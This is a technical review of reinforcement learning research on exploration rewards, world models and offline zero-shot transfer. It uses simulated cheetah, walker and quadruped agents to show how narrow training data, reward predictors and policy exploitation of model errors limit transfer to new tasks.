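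Rewarding an agent for disagreement has a practical advantage over the older method of rewarding it for prediction error. Suppose an action produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however often the agent repeats the action. An agent rewarded for prediction error could therefore repeat the action forever. All five networks in an ensemble also learn to predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero and an agent rewarded for disagreement moves on.

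Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, introduced this reward and tested it on that weakness. In a toy environment made of handwritten digits, an image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even after long training, whereas disagreement fell to almost zero for both digits. They also put agents in a simulated maze. One version had a television showing random images, and the agent could change the channel. The two rewards worked about equally well without the television, but disagreement worked better when it was present.

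The fading depends on having enough samples. Sekar and colleagues also note a limitation of using a fixed width: when the true noise varies, their method measures only information about the average outcome. An agent would stop exploring an action once it could predict the average result, even if it couldn't predict how much the results vary. Neither point is likely to explain the cheetah result, since the simulated physics has no random noise. The cheetah needs exploration to get it into unfamiliar movements.

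### Looking for novelty before it happens

Most earlier curiosity methods compute novelty only after the agent has acted. The agent measures how surprising the result was and reinforces the behavior that led to it. By the time the policy has learned to return to that place, the predictor has trained on it and it is no longer surprising. In *Plan2Explore*, a plain-language account of the work, Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak (2020) say that such agents can only repeat exploration that succeeded in the past.

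Calculating prediction error requires the real next state, whereas the formula for D uses only the current state and an action, so Plan2Explore can evaluate disagreement for states that exist only in its world model, many steps ahead. This could help the cheetah learn a somersault, which requires it to lower its body, push off hard and keep rotating. The opening moves may already be familiar, in which case an agent that looks only one step ahead would find nothing new in them, but one that imagines the whole sequence can find the disagreement at the end and learn the opening moves to reach it.

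Sekar and colleagues tested this with a variant called Retrospective Disagreement, which plans only one step away from states in the replay data. After 3.5 million environment steps of exploration, they trained policies for the cheetah's ordinary forward run without further interaction. Plan2Explore's policy scored 784.45, and the one-step variant's scored 9.11. This is strong evidence that planning further ahead matters for the cheetah. It isn't enough on its own, because MAX, an earlier exploration method that also plans ahead, scored 0.76 when they adapted it to images.

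### The four-task test

For the main comparison, Dreamer gathered all its data while training on the forward-running reward. Plan2Explore gathered data by seeking disagreement, and the random-data baseline by acting at random. Sekar and colleagues took snapshots of each agent during training and measured its zero-shot performance on the four cheetah tasks. The agents had the same architecture and model size. Plan2Explore uses a larger network than the original Dreamer, so the comparison would otherwise have favored it.

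| Agent | How it gathered data | Run forward | The other three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | learning to run forward | 888.84 | about the same as random data |
| Plan2Explore | seeking disagreement | 784.45 | good on all three, better than Dreamer |
| Random-data baseline | random actions | 0.78 | reference for comparison |

The forward scores in the table come from the same paper's larger comparison, at 3.5 million steps. For the new tasks, Sekar and colleagues published only curves. Dreamer did well at the task it had trained on and failed at the other three. They single out its failure at running backward as a surprise. They conclude that Plan2Explore had learned a "global" model of the cheetah's environment and that Dreamer had not.

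The direction of the gap is clear, but its size is uncertain. Each curve is an average of three training runs with different random seeds, smoothed with a moving average over five data points. The paper uses a 20-point window elsewhere but a shorter one here to show the general trend. The comparison also didn't include an agent trained to run backward or flip, so it doesn't show how close Plan2Explore came to an agent trained specifically for those tasks.

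"About the same as random data" is also not very informative when the baseline may be close to zero. If random data do as badly on backward running as on forward running, any two failing agents will get similar scores, even if one is much closer to success. The test also didn't let Dreamer practice the new tasks, so it doesn't show whether the forward runner's model would have given it a head start. Sekar and colleagues did allow 150,000 steps of practice in a separate experiment on standard tasks, but there they compared exploring agents with a Dreamer agent that had trained on the right task all along.

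The experiment covers one body, one training task and one direction of transfer. It does not test a cheetah trained to flip, which might gather more varied data than one trained to run because it would probably land in many awkward positions and have to get out of them. A single example also cannot establish that task-specific world models fail in general.

Plan2Explore may have succeeded at the flip task because its data already included flips the cheetah made while exploring. Rybkin and colleagues report that its exploration on the Control Suite bodies produced jumping, running and flipping. A zero-shot test rules out further practice, but the agent may have made the movement before, so the test shows little about whether either model could predict movements far from its data.

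### Four ways the forward runner could have failed

The backward run may have failed because Dreamer had a bad model of the cheetah's physics. But a new policy trained in imagination also depends on several other things, and any of them could have caused the failure.

The transition model is the most obvious possible cause. A cheetah that has spent most of its training running forward has little data on moving backward and perhaps none on a full somersault, so the model may predict the results of those actions incorrectly. However, its data are more varied than the two-posture runner's, because by default Dreamer's record includes the five random episodes, the clumsy attempts before the cheetah could run, and the noise in its later actions. The random episodes are still only five of the 3,500 in the training run.

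The reward predictor could fail even if the transition model were perfect. The backward reward is zero whenever the cheetah moves forward, so nearly every step of a skilled forward runner's data is relabelled with a reward of 0. A predictor that outputs 0 for every state would be almost exactly right on these data. Inside the world model, the new policy could then run backward at full speed and receive no reward, so training would not reinforce this behaviour. The data are slightly more useful for the flip tasks, because a running cheetah rocks and earns small flip rewards, but they may contain few or no examples of the high rewards for turning over.

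The imagined sequences are also limited by where they start and how short they are. They begin from recorded states and last 15 steps, and Sekar and colleagues apply each action for two environment steps, so a sequence covers 30 of the 1000 steps in an episode. A cheetah at full gallop would have to brake before it could earn any reward for running backward. To flip, it would have to pass through upside-down postures that never appear among the starting points. The value network is supposed to account for rewards beyond the end of the sequence, but it is trained on the same sequences, so its estimates may not reflect anything that happens later.

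These three problems all come from narrow data. The fourth, which Grimm and colleagues describe for value-equivalent models, is that the old reward may have shaped the internal state itself. This seems the least likely of the four for Dreamer, because the decoder has to reproduce the whole image from the internal state, and an upside-down cheetah looks very different from an upright one. When Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on reward prediction alone, it was not sufficient to solve their tasks. Reconstructing images worked best on most of them. Much of what the model learns evidently comes from images, though the reward may still have some influence.

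The four-task test cannot separate the effect of narrow data from the reward's effect on the world model, because Plan2Explore both gathers different data from Dreamer and trains its world model without a task reward. Training two more agents could have separated these effects. One would train a new world model, with no reward term, on the forward runner's recordings. The other would train a world model with the forward reward on Plan2Explore's recordings. If the first failed and the second succeeded, the data would be the cause. Sekar and colleagues do not report either agent, although later experiments have tested some of these causes individually.

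The test discards the old policy, so that policy does not explain Dreamer's failure. The result is interesting because Dreamer failed even after getting a new policy, a new value network and correct rewards for everything it had recorded.

### Later world models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the four-task cheetah test with DreamerV3 (a later version of Dreamer) or any newer world model, so the evidence for the specialist's failure still comes from the original three seeds and from related experiments. The procedure is still in use, however. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) adapts DreamerV3 to new tasks by relabelling its replay data and training a new actor, value network and reward predictor. *SENSEI* (2025) starts from data that an agent gathered with the exploration reward of Sekar and colleagues.

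*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses the most similar method, adding 24 intrinsic rewards to DreamerV3. Ensemble disagreement was still among the strongest of these rewards on Control Suite tasks when agents received joint readings instead of images. In one experiment, walkers explored for a million steps, and new policies trained inside their world models then had to stand, walk and run. The paper compared these walkers with one that had gathered its data while learning only to stand. That walker faced an easier test than the cheetah, because a walker has to stay upright to walk or run, whereas running backward doesn't involve running forward.

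The comparison between the standing specialist and the explorers also has the same flaw as the original, because any difference could come from either the data or the reward's effect on the world model. While an agent explores, Keller and colleagues block the task reward from influencing the world model. When an agent trains on a task, they let the reward influence it and add another training signal based on predicted values.

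In *GenRL*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect of the data. Their world model resembles DreamerV3's but has no reward term, so no task can shape it directly. They specify tasks in words, such as "lying down horizontally". A separate network translates the words into a sequence of the model's internal states, and the policy earns reward for matching that sequence. This avoids the problem of a reward predictor trained only on zero rewards. The model also generates its own starting states, so the policy does not depend on recorded ones.

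A walker experiment compared world models trained on different parts of a dataset: the replay data of agents learning to stand, walk or run, the data of a Plan2Explore agent, and all of these combined. It used ten seeds per condition, which makes it more reliable than the cheetah test. The complete dataset gave the best results across the walker's tasks, and the exploration data came second. Of the three single-task datasets, running was the most useful and standing the most limiting, though the standing data were enough for simple tasks such as lying down and sitting on the knees.

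Narrow data can therefore hurt transfer even when the world model is trained without rewards. The datasets differ in size, which makes the comparison less fair: the exploration set has about a million observations, twice as many as each specialist's set, and the complete set has 2.5 million. But size cannot explain why running data were better than standing data, since those two sets are equally large. A walker learning to run presumably stumbles, stands and walks along the way, while one that has learned to stand stays in place. The network that translates words into states may also have failed on unfamiliar movements, because it learned from the same recordings as the world model.

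In *AnyGoal*, a more recent benchmark that goes beyond Dreamer and its relatives, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of world model on recordings of experts pursuing one goal, then tested them on other goals in the same environment. In one task, an expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The new goal is to avoid the block, which only requires moving around a flat surface. A model trained on the pushing data did poorly at it. Failures of this kind appeared across all the main types of model they tested, including some that generate future images and some that predict only compressed features.

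They explain how such a model can go wrong while predicting its training data very well. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of the next state and π(a | s) the expert's probability of choosing each action. The recordings then follow

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

The left-hand side no longer includes the action. If the expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can ignore the action it receives and predict what usually happens next. In the pushing task, an expert that is far from the block always moves toward it. The model can learn that the expert approaches the block without learning that a command to go left moves the expert left. When Nam and colleagues fed the model other actions in such states, its predictions changed less than they should have.

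A model trained on a forward-running cheetah could learn the same shortcut. At full gallop, each posture comes with nearly the same joint commands every time, so the model can predict the next posture well from the current one while ignoring the commands. For a policy trained inside such a model, reversing the commands would change nothing. Dreamer's exploration noise and early failures make this less likely by adding variety to its replay data, and the expert recordings in *AnyGoal* may well be narrower than that data.

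Nam and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they misread the images. They gave some models the true state of the environment, such as the positions of the objects, and these models still became worse at both prediction and planning when the goal changed. Misreading the images therefore can't be the whole cause in their tasks. They had chosen the new goals so that every individual position and action was familiar and only the combinations were rare. In the cheetah's new tasks, individual states can be unfamiliar too, because running backward involves velocities that a forward runner seldom has, and a somersault involves postures it may never have encountered.

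## Experiments that reuse recorded data under a new reward

When a policy trained inside a world model fails at a new task, the recordings may have lacked the necessary experience, or the world model may have learned too little from them. A simpler design trains a new policy directly on the recorded steps, using the new task's rewards and no world model. A failure must then come from the recordings or the learning algorithm.

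### Collect, relabel, learn

Yarats and colleagues built ExORL, a collection of datasets for simulated bodies, to test the collect, relabel and learn procedure described earlier. Most of the datasets hold a million steps, or 1,000 episodes. The new policy starts with fresh networks, so the old task can influence it only through the recordings. The rewards come from the task's formula rather than a learned predictor, so prediction errors can't affect them.

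One of the nine data collectors acts at random, and the other eight follow intrinsic rewards. The transfer tests use a collector called Proto, which earns reward for covering as many different states as possible. For comparison, the researchers also recorded agents that were learning a single task from that task's reward.

These tests used three learning algorithms. One of them, behaviour cloning, copies the recorded action in each state and ignores rewards, so relabelling the rewards has no effect on it. If the recordings come from an agent that runs forward, behaviour cloning produces another agent that runs forward, whatever the new task is.

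TD3 learns a value function and a policy that looks for the action with the highest value. For each recorded step, it moves the value estimate toward

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the relabelled reward and π(s′) is the action the new policy would take next. (TD3 has two value networks and uses the lower of their two estimates.) It was built for agents that keep gathering experience, and with a fixed dataset it can go wrong, because the recordings may not show what π(s′) does.

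Suppose the two-posture runner's record includes stepping right and idling but no crouching. On the reversed task, idling forever is worth 0, and in the world where a crouched runner slips to the right, crouching is worth −1.8. If the value network happens to assign crouching a value of 5, the policy will choose it, and the estimate for idling will move toward 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent that could still act would crouch and correct the estimate from the result, but an offline learner can't, so the error stays and spreads to other actions.

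TD3+BC reduces this risk by penalising the policy for departing from the record. Its policy maximises

λ Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is the recorded action and λ sets how much value counts against imitation.

### From standing to walking, and from forward to backward

In the walker experiment, one agent gathered data while learning to stand, and a Proto agent gathered data without any task. New TD3 policies then learned to stand, walk, run and flip from each dataset. Policies trained on the Proto agent's data scored 106% higher on average.

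Some of that gap probably comes from the learning algorithm. Plain TD3 has trouble with narrow data even on the task the data came from, where TD3+BC does better. The average includes standing, so it reflects both this weakness and the data's lack of walking, running and flipping.

A second experiment used all three learners, with separate results for the data task and the transfer task. For the walker, the data task was standing and the transfer task was walking; for the cheetah, they were running forward and running backward. The specialists' data gave strong results on the data tasks but did not transfer. Proto's data worked for both tasks, but only when the learner was TD3.

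This result matches that of Sekar and colleagues, but this experiment used no world model and had ten random seeds instead of three. The new networks failed to learn backward running from the forward runner's data even though they had never trained on the forward-running reward, so narrow recordings alone are enough to cause the failure.

The researchers also added exploration to the specialist's training by giving an agent the sum of the task reward and Proto's intrinsic reward. Its data were good enough for the walker to go from standing to walking, but the cheetah still largely failed to run backward. Yarats and colleagues suggest that this is because a walker has to stand to walk, whereas running forward and running backward occupy very different parts of the state space.

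The amount of reward an agent loses by exploring may also matter. A walker can take a few steps while upright and still collect most of its standing reward. A cheetah has to brake before it can move backward, and it earns no forward reward while moving backward. It will explore in that direction only if the novelty is worth more than the forward reward it loses.

### Why a quarter of the data can be enough

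Combining the recordings worked better than combining the rewards. Yarats and colleagues drew episodes at random from the specialist's data and from Proto's, keeping the total at 1,000. TD3 did almost as well on the transfer tasks with 250 exploratory episodes in the mixture as with 1,000. These episodes may have helped more than the exploration bonus did because the agent that recorded them was not rewarded for running, so it gave up no reward by exploring. Without a test on the 250 exploratory episodes alone, it is unclear whether the specialist's 750 episodes contributed anything.

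TD3+BC and behaviour cloning gained little from the mixture because the imitation penalty pulls the policy toward the forward gait, even though the data contain the right action. Suppose the same posture occurs in both sets of recordings. In three quarters of the cases, the recorded command to one joint is +1, which suits forward running. In the rest it is −1, which suits backward running. The imitation penalty is smallest at the average command, 0.5, where it is 0.75. At the correct command, −1, it is 3.

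The comparison between learners isn't entirely even, because the researchers tuned the more cautious algorithms on recordings of an agent learning the cheetah's forward run. Settings that suit such narrow data may keep a policy too close to the recorded behavior when the data are varied, so a weaker penalty might have worked better.

Wide coverage doesn't guarantee good results either. When a robot arm had to reach a target, data from random actions gave better results than data from any of the eight exploration methods. The exploration methods had driven the arm into positions outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. A cheetah trained on exploratory data also ran forward much less well than the best policy, probably because the exploration methods rarely reached high speeds.

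When the researchers varied the amount of the same kind of data for the walker from 100,000 to 10 million steps, scores generally rose with size, but gains on the running task began to level off before the policy was optimal. The early recordings also mattered, since a policy that learned only from the later part of an explorer's data did worse. The same may be true of specialists, in which case a recording of a finished forward runner would be even less useful for transfer than the full record of its training, which includes its early stumbles.

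### Tasks at graded distances

In *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) ran a similar study at about the same time, but graded the transfer tasks by difficulty. One agent gathered data while learning a training task, and seven others gathered data without a task, one of them by acting at random. Each dataset had five million steps. They used Critic Regularised Regression to learn from the data. This algorithm copies a recorded action only if it estimates that the action is better than what the current policy would do on average.

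The table gives the targets for four of the five bodies. The point mass slides around a flat arena, and the finger turns a spinner. A negative speed means moving backward.

| Body | Training | Easy transfer | Medium transfer | Hard transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, both coordinates | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Finger, spinner angle | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| Cheetah, forward speed | 2.5 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
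| Walker, forward speed | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

For the point mass and the finger, data from the training task worked best for that task. When the target changed even slightly, this data could do worse than data gathered without a task. But the results varied a lot, and more distant targets were not always harder. The point mass's medium target is in a corner of the arena, which may make it easier to find than a nearer target in open space.

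For the cheetah and the walker, the advantage of task-free data was less clear. Lambert and colleagues suggest that these environments need less diverse exploration because they were designed with particular behaviours in mind. That may be so, but the test also differed importantly from ExORL's. A backward speed of 1.1 is slow compared with the 10 metres per second needed for maximum reward in ExORL's kind of running task, and a cheetah still learning to run forward may well lurch backward that fast.

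The exploratory data were also poor. In a separate test on ordinary walking, the best task-free dataset led to a score of 455.54, compared with 980.05 for data from an agent that had learned to walk and 146.76 for random data. If the explorers hardly ever walked, their data could not give much of an advantage at any walking speed. The learning algorithm, Critic Regularised Regression, may have made this worse, since it did less well than TD3 on exploratory data in ExORL's tests.

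Starting positions can also provide coverage. In one task, an agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Data from random actions led to a score of 943.04, largely because some episodes began close to success. After a change to the starting positions ruled out trivial solutions, random data led to a score of 0, while the best explorer's data still led to 965.45.

### Learning a body from one task and imitating another

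Zhang and colleagues found that a model can sometimes learn enough from recordings of one task to be used for another. They tested this with imitation, so the new policy never received a reward.

The researchers first trained a Dreamer agent on each task for a million steps and kept its replay data. They then trained a new world model on this data to predict observations, without any reward. Next, they froze the model and gave it 100 recordings of an expert performing a different task. The recordings contained the expert's observations but not its actions, which a new policy had to infer. At each update, the model calculated how likely the expert's observations would be under the policy's actions, and training changed the policy to make them more likely. The final score was the policy's reward in the real environment as a percentage of the expert's.

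For the walker, transfer worked best between walking and running, in both directions, and from standing to running. In these cases the method did much better than the main baseline, which learns to predict the action between successive observations and then imitates the predicted actions. Almost every method still did better when the recordings and demonstrations came from the same task.

The cheetah's results were weaker, with the apparent exception of running backward. Most versions of the method imitated the backward expert well, but that expert averaged only 218.50 points out of a possible 500, while the forward expert averaged 888.65 out of 1000. A poor backward run could therefore earn a high percentage of the expert's score.

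These successes are compatible with the failures in ExORL because imitation is an easier problem. The demonstration provides the sequence of postures, so the policy doesn't have to discover a gait or find the reward. The world model only has to learn which actions produce the next posture. Data from a walker learning to stand probably includes enough swaying, stepping and falling for a model to learn some of this.

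The researchers combined the standing and walking data with random data and data from Plan2Explore, but left out all running data. A model trained on this mixture was still better for imitating a runner than a model trained on any one of those datasets, except when the model received the body's full state.

On these tasks, the old reward seems to have done harm mainly by narrowing the data, rather than by damaging the world model directly. Dreamer normally trains its world model to predict reward as well as images. Zhang and colleagues found that the Dreamer agents' original models still worked about as well for imitation as the new ones trained on the same recordings without a reward.

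### Small or uniform recordings

ExORL's data are still a standard test. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), for instance, uses its exploratory recordings of the walker, the cheetah and the quadruped. Recordings from real machines are rarely as varied. In his thesis, Jeen describes them as small and homogeneous, because the controllers that produced them were not designed to vary their behavior. Using an exploring agent to gather better data from a real system can be slow, expensive or dangerous.

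Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, studied how poor data affect forward-backward agents, which learn from recordings for a whole family of tasks and receive the actual reward only at the end. As the data became fewer or less varied, the agents predicted higher values but scored lower. They were overestimating the value of actions missing from the data. The same error can mislead TD3, but here it affected many tasks at once.

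Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective. In simplified form, it is

α × ( highest Q(s, a) over all actions − Q(s, recorded action) )

averaged over the recorded steps and over many tasks. The penalty is large when an action outside the record looks much better than the recorded one, so training lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions. The factor α sets how strongly.

A maze experiment showed the effect using an exploratory dataset with every leftward push removed. The remaining data were still enough to reach two goals. The ordinary agent overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while the agent with the penalty reached both.

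The main tests used a random sample of 100,000 steps from each of three ExORL datasets. The average score over 17 tasks, on four bodies other than the cheetah, was 99 for the ordinary agent and 148 with the penalty. With the full datasets, the scores were 256 and 267. The penalty helped most when data were scarce, but having more data helped far more than the penalty did. The penalty also could not make up for uninformative data, as nearly all the methods did badly on the small sample of random actions.

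Recordings of a single task were even harder to learn from. Jeen and colleagues trained the same agents on recordings of a similar cheetah and walker pursuing one task, then tested them on that task. The ordinary agent reached about 10% of the score of a cautious single-task learner, and adding the penalty raised this to about 68%. The result shows that an agent trained for many tasks on narrow data can fail even at the task it has recordings of, but it doesn't measure transfer to a new task.

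Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, present BREEZE, a method that keeps learning closer to the recorded actions. It estimates the value of the next state from the best actions in the data, so it doesn't need to guess at actions outside them. Its policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

μ(a | s) × exp( α × advantage )

where μ is how often the action occurs in the data, and the advantage is how much better it is than the state's estimated value on the new task.

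This avoids the averaging that hampers TD3+BC. In the earlier posture, the command was +1 in 75% of the recordings and −1 in 25%. If −1 is good enough on the new task to get nine times the weight of +1, its probability rises from 25% to 75%. BREEZE uses a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, because such a model can represent two separate groups of commands without producing the useless value between them. It then samples several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

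The table compares BREEZE with an ordinary forward-backward agent. Each score covers four tasks for one body. RND collects data by steering toward states where a network's predictions are still poor.

| Body and collector | Ordinary, 100,000 steps | BREEZE, 100,000 steps | Ordinary, full data | BREEZE, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, RND | 264 | 525 | 661 | 693 |
| Walker, Proto | 415 | 553 | 650 | 663 |
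| Quadruped, RND | 176 | 474 | 671 | 725 |
| Quadruped, Proto | 198 | 181 | 222 | 389 |

With the smaller sample of the walker's RND data, the ordinary agent lost 60% of its score, while BREEZE lost only 24%. The small sample evidently contained the information for a much better policy, but the ordinary agent failed to use it. The quadruped with Proto data is the exception, though the scores there varied widely between runs. The full-data scores are also somewhat inflated, because Zheng and colleagues report the highest average that each method reached during training, and someone who had only recordings could not tell when a method had reached it.

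BREEZE succeeded with 100,000 steps, but they were sampled at random from a varied dataset and so were still varied. That result doesn't show that BREEZE could learn to run backward from a forward runner's data. Even a million steps from a forward runner cover only a narrow range of behavior, and giving more weight to the best recorded action doesn't help if every recorded action serves the forward gait.

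*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) changes an earlier stage of learning, in which the agent learns features that describe each state. Agents that prepare for many tasks need these features, and many learn them by estimating where various policies would lead. With narrow data, those policies choose unrecorded actions, which introduces errors into the features. The new method instead learns features by predicting what follows the recorded actions, so it needs no policy at this stage. Prediction alone made the features of different states increasingly similar, so the researchers added a term that keeps them distinct. They report that the method still learns good policies from some low-coverage data on which earlier methods do poorly.

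### What relabelling takes for granted

Relabelling works only if the researcher can compute the new reward from what the recordings contain. Lambert and colleagues state this condition and note that many tasks meet it. The cheetah's velocity is part of its recorded state, so the data is easy to relabel with a reward for running backward. The researcher could not compute a reward for quiet footsteps unless the recordings also included sound.

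The usual zero-shot test specifies the new task by giving the agent a set of states with their rewards, up to 10,000 in the work of Jeen and colleagues. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) instead has the agent explore after training to find out what earns reward, so good coverage in the recorded data is no longer enough.

Even with correct rewards, the recorded data must include some rewarded states and actions that lead to them. If the cheetah is rewarded for moving backward but never does so in the recordings, a value of 0 for every recorded action satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, and these values don't favor any action over another.

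The recorded episodes don't have to include a complete example of the new task. Suppose a cheetah brakes from a run to a standstill in one episode and lurches backward from a standstill in another. TD3 can join the two because the value of moving backward propagates through the shared standstill to the braking before it. A few hundred episodes of undirected exploration can therefore be enough to learn a backward run that no agent performed from start to finish.

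An agent can collect good data for a task with a new reward without learning a policy that is useful for it, or learn a useful policy but collect poor data. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) tests both the data and the policy, and notes that the two tests may rank exploration methods differently.

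## Where the error arises: data, world model, policy or weights

Narrow recordings alone can make an agent fail at a new task, but that doesn't explain how the failure develops in an agent that learns in a world model, or what happens when an agent keeps its old networks and practises the new task. To find out, researchers have to hold some parts of an agent fixed while they replace others.

### Three agents with the same experience

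Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, trained three DreamerV3 agents on each of 31 tasks, including the cheetah and quadruped running tasks, robot-arm tasks and simple video games. The active agent learned from data it collected itself over a million steps. The other two agents learned offline, starting with new random weights and collecting no data of their own. The passive agent trained on the active agent's complete record, so it could learn from the best episodes from the beginning. The tandem agent trained on exactly the same batches as the active agent, in the same order.

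On many tasks, both offline agents did worse than the active agent, and the tandem agent did so especially often. If only the data mattered, the tandem agent should have done as well as the active one. In a maze where a ball has to travel between opposite corners, only the active agent reached the goal. However, the passive agent sometimes learned faster at first.

Two image classifiers trained on the same pictures usually end up about equally good, even if they start with different random weights. To test how much the starting weights matter in reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues blended the active agent's initial weights with a small share of other random weights. Even a slight change eventually led to a large difference in score, though they ran this test with only one seed.

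### How a policy exploits its model

The policy trains on predicted rewards, so it moves toward behavior whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a cheetah can choose among ten gaits that would each earn 500 points, and the model's prediction for each gait has an independent error drawn uniformly from −100 to +100 points. The predicted score of the highest-ranked gait will be about 82 points too high on average.

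The active agent tries that gait, scores lower than the model predicted and adds the episode to its data, which improves the model where the policy was exploiting it. The offline agents never try the gait, so the error remains and the policy keeps training on it. The active agent's recorded data doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects the model errors that the active agent's policy exploited, and a policy with different starting weights exploits different errors.

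A second loop begins when the offline policy runs in the real environment. It enters a state that the recordings don't cover, and the world model computes a misleading internal state from the observations. The policy then chooses a poor action, which leads to an even less familiar state. In one maze episode, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was far away. The cheetah's failures while running included turning over.

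The recordings from the maze support this account. Chen and colleagues divided the maze into cells and counted how many visits to the cells along each agent's final route were in its training data. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The offline agents' value networks also predicted high returns for episodes that earned little.

The ball sometimes headed the wrong way while still in familiar parts of the maze, where the model's errors were small, so unfamiliar states can't be the whole explanation. Training had already damaged the policy before the second loop began. The damage was harder to see in the cheetah, because a slight flaw in a gait is less obvious than a ball rolling the wrong way.

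Model error is also an imperfect sign of failure. In a game about crossing a busy road, the passive agent played badly even though its average error stayed low. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a collision immediately sends the player back to a familiar starting point, before errors can build up.

### Giving the offline agents the active agent's model

Chen and colleagues gave a tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, so that only the policy and value network differed. This removed nearly all of the gap between the two agents on the hopper's hopping task, but a large gap remained on the quadruped. The model and the policy both contributed to the gap, in proportions that depended on the task.

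They also froze the active agent's final world model and trained a new policy inside it. This brought no comparable benefit, even though the model came from an agent that had learned the task. They argue that a model needs continuing correction from the policy that uses it. A frozen model may be accurate in the states the old policy visited but wrong in the states a new policy reaches while searching for reward.

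The zero-shot cheetah test also trains a new policy inside a frozen world model. Errors in Dreamer's model might have hurt a new policy even with the old goal, so the new goal may not explain all of Dreamer's failure. But Plan2Explore's new policies also trained in a frozen model and did well, so freezing the model isn't enough to cause failure. The difference must lie in what the two models had learned.

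Chen and colleagues' experiments support the mechanism, but they kept the task fixed and so didn't directly measure what happens when the goal reverses. A reversal would probably make exploitation worse, because a policy that seeks backward reward has to leave the states the forward runner usually visits almost at once.

### Which extra data repair the damage

Chen and colleagues split the active agent's record in half and found that a passive agent trained on the later, mostly successful half generally did worse than one trained on the full record. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain this, because an equally small sample drawn from the whole record gave better results. The early failures evidently teach the model what happens away from the successful path. The maze with camera images was an exception. The active agent had solved it before the halfway point, so the later episodes repeated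 the same routes, and adding them to the early data made the data less varied.

Training on data from an agent that explored by ensemble disagreement usually kept the offline agents from failing. On some tasks, the passive agent trained on this data matched an active agent that had pursued the task throughout. But on two tasks, making a quadruped run using image observations and making a robot arm pick up and place an object, agents trained on pure exploration data scored much lower than those trained on task data. Most of the explorer's movements had little to do with these tasks.

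A mixed reward can keep exploration closer to what the task needs:

r = w_task × r_task + w_expl × r_disagreement

The two weights add up to 1. An exploration weight of 0.5 worked best for the quadruped's run, while 0.9 worked best for the maze and the pick-and-place task. Weighting exploration doesn't guarantee coverage for a different goal. In experiments by Yarats and colleagues, adding an exploration bonus to the forward reward still left the cheetah largely unable to run backward.

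The most direct fix is to let the passive agent act. Chen and colleagues had it collect 2,000 steps at regular intervals and add them to its existing data. When these steps made up 10% of the data, the passive agent's scores recovered to about the active agent's level. At 1%, training fluctuated, and on some tasks the agent did worse than with no new data.

They then let the agent collect data only when it seemed to need more. Every 5,000 steps they compared the model's error on four test episodes with its error on the recordings. If the test error was more than 1.35 times the error on the recordings, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. This worked about as well as the fixed 10% schedule and added 5.67% more data on average. The table gives the amounts for the bodies used in locomotion.

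| Task | Added data with joint readings | Added data with images |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 10.44% | 6.53% |
| Walker, walk | 18.27% | 7.87% |
| Hopper, hop | 4.31% | 4.00% |
| Quadruped, run | 2.53% | 2.93% |
| Humanoid, walk | 17.78% | 3.60% |

These percentages understate the interaction required because they leave out the test episodes. A million-step run with a check every 5,000 steps needs 200 checks of four episodes each, or 800 episodes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this extra interaction and note that the checks could be less frequent. On a real robot, each check would still let a possibly faulty policy control the machine.

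### Different methods on identical data

A researcher can also keep the data fixed and change how the agent learns from them. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a planner that uses a learned model with five model-free methods. They built 23 datasets of varying quality for two navigation environments and gave every method states and actions without rewards.

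The planner's model compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change under a given action. It doesn't learn a policy. To reach a goal, it searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ_t ‖ z_goal − z_t ‖

Here z_t is the predicted state after t steps, and the double bars denote distance. In most tests, the agent performed one action from its plan, observed the result and planned again.

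With 3 million steps of good data from an environment with two rooms, the planner did worst, reaching 79.6% of its goals compared with 86.0% to 100% for the other methods. When no recorded episode passed through the door between the rooms, the planner's success rate fell to 34.4%, but four of the five model-free methods did worse, falling to between 8.4% and 26.3%. The fifth, HILP, still reached every goal. HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and trains a policy to move in any chosen direction through that representation.

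The new task was to escape from a pursuer. The three methods that used goals as targets, and a fourth that imitates goal-reaching, could not attempt it because they can only move toward a goal. Sobal and colleagues adapted the other two methods without further training, by changing the sign of the planner's cost and reversing the direction given to HILP's policy. The planner evaded the pursuer more often than HILP and kept a greater distance from it.

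Changing a sign misled the two-posture runner, but it was harmless here because the planner has no stored values from the old task. It changes the sign of the cost at each predicted step and then searches for a new sequence of actions.

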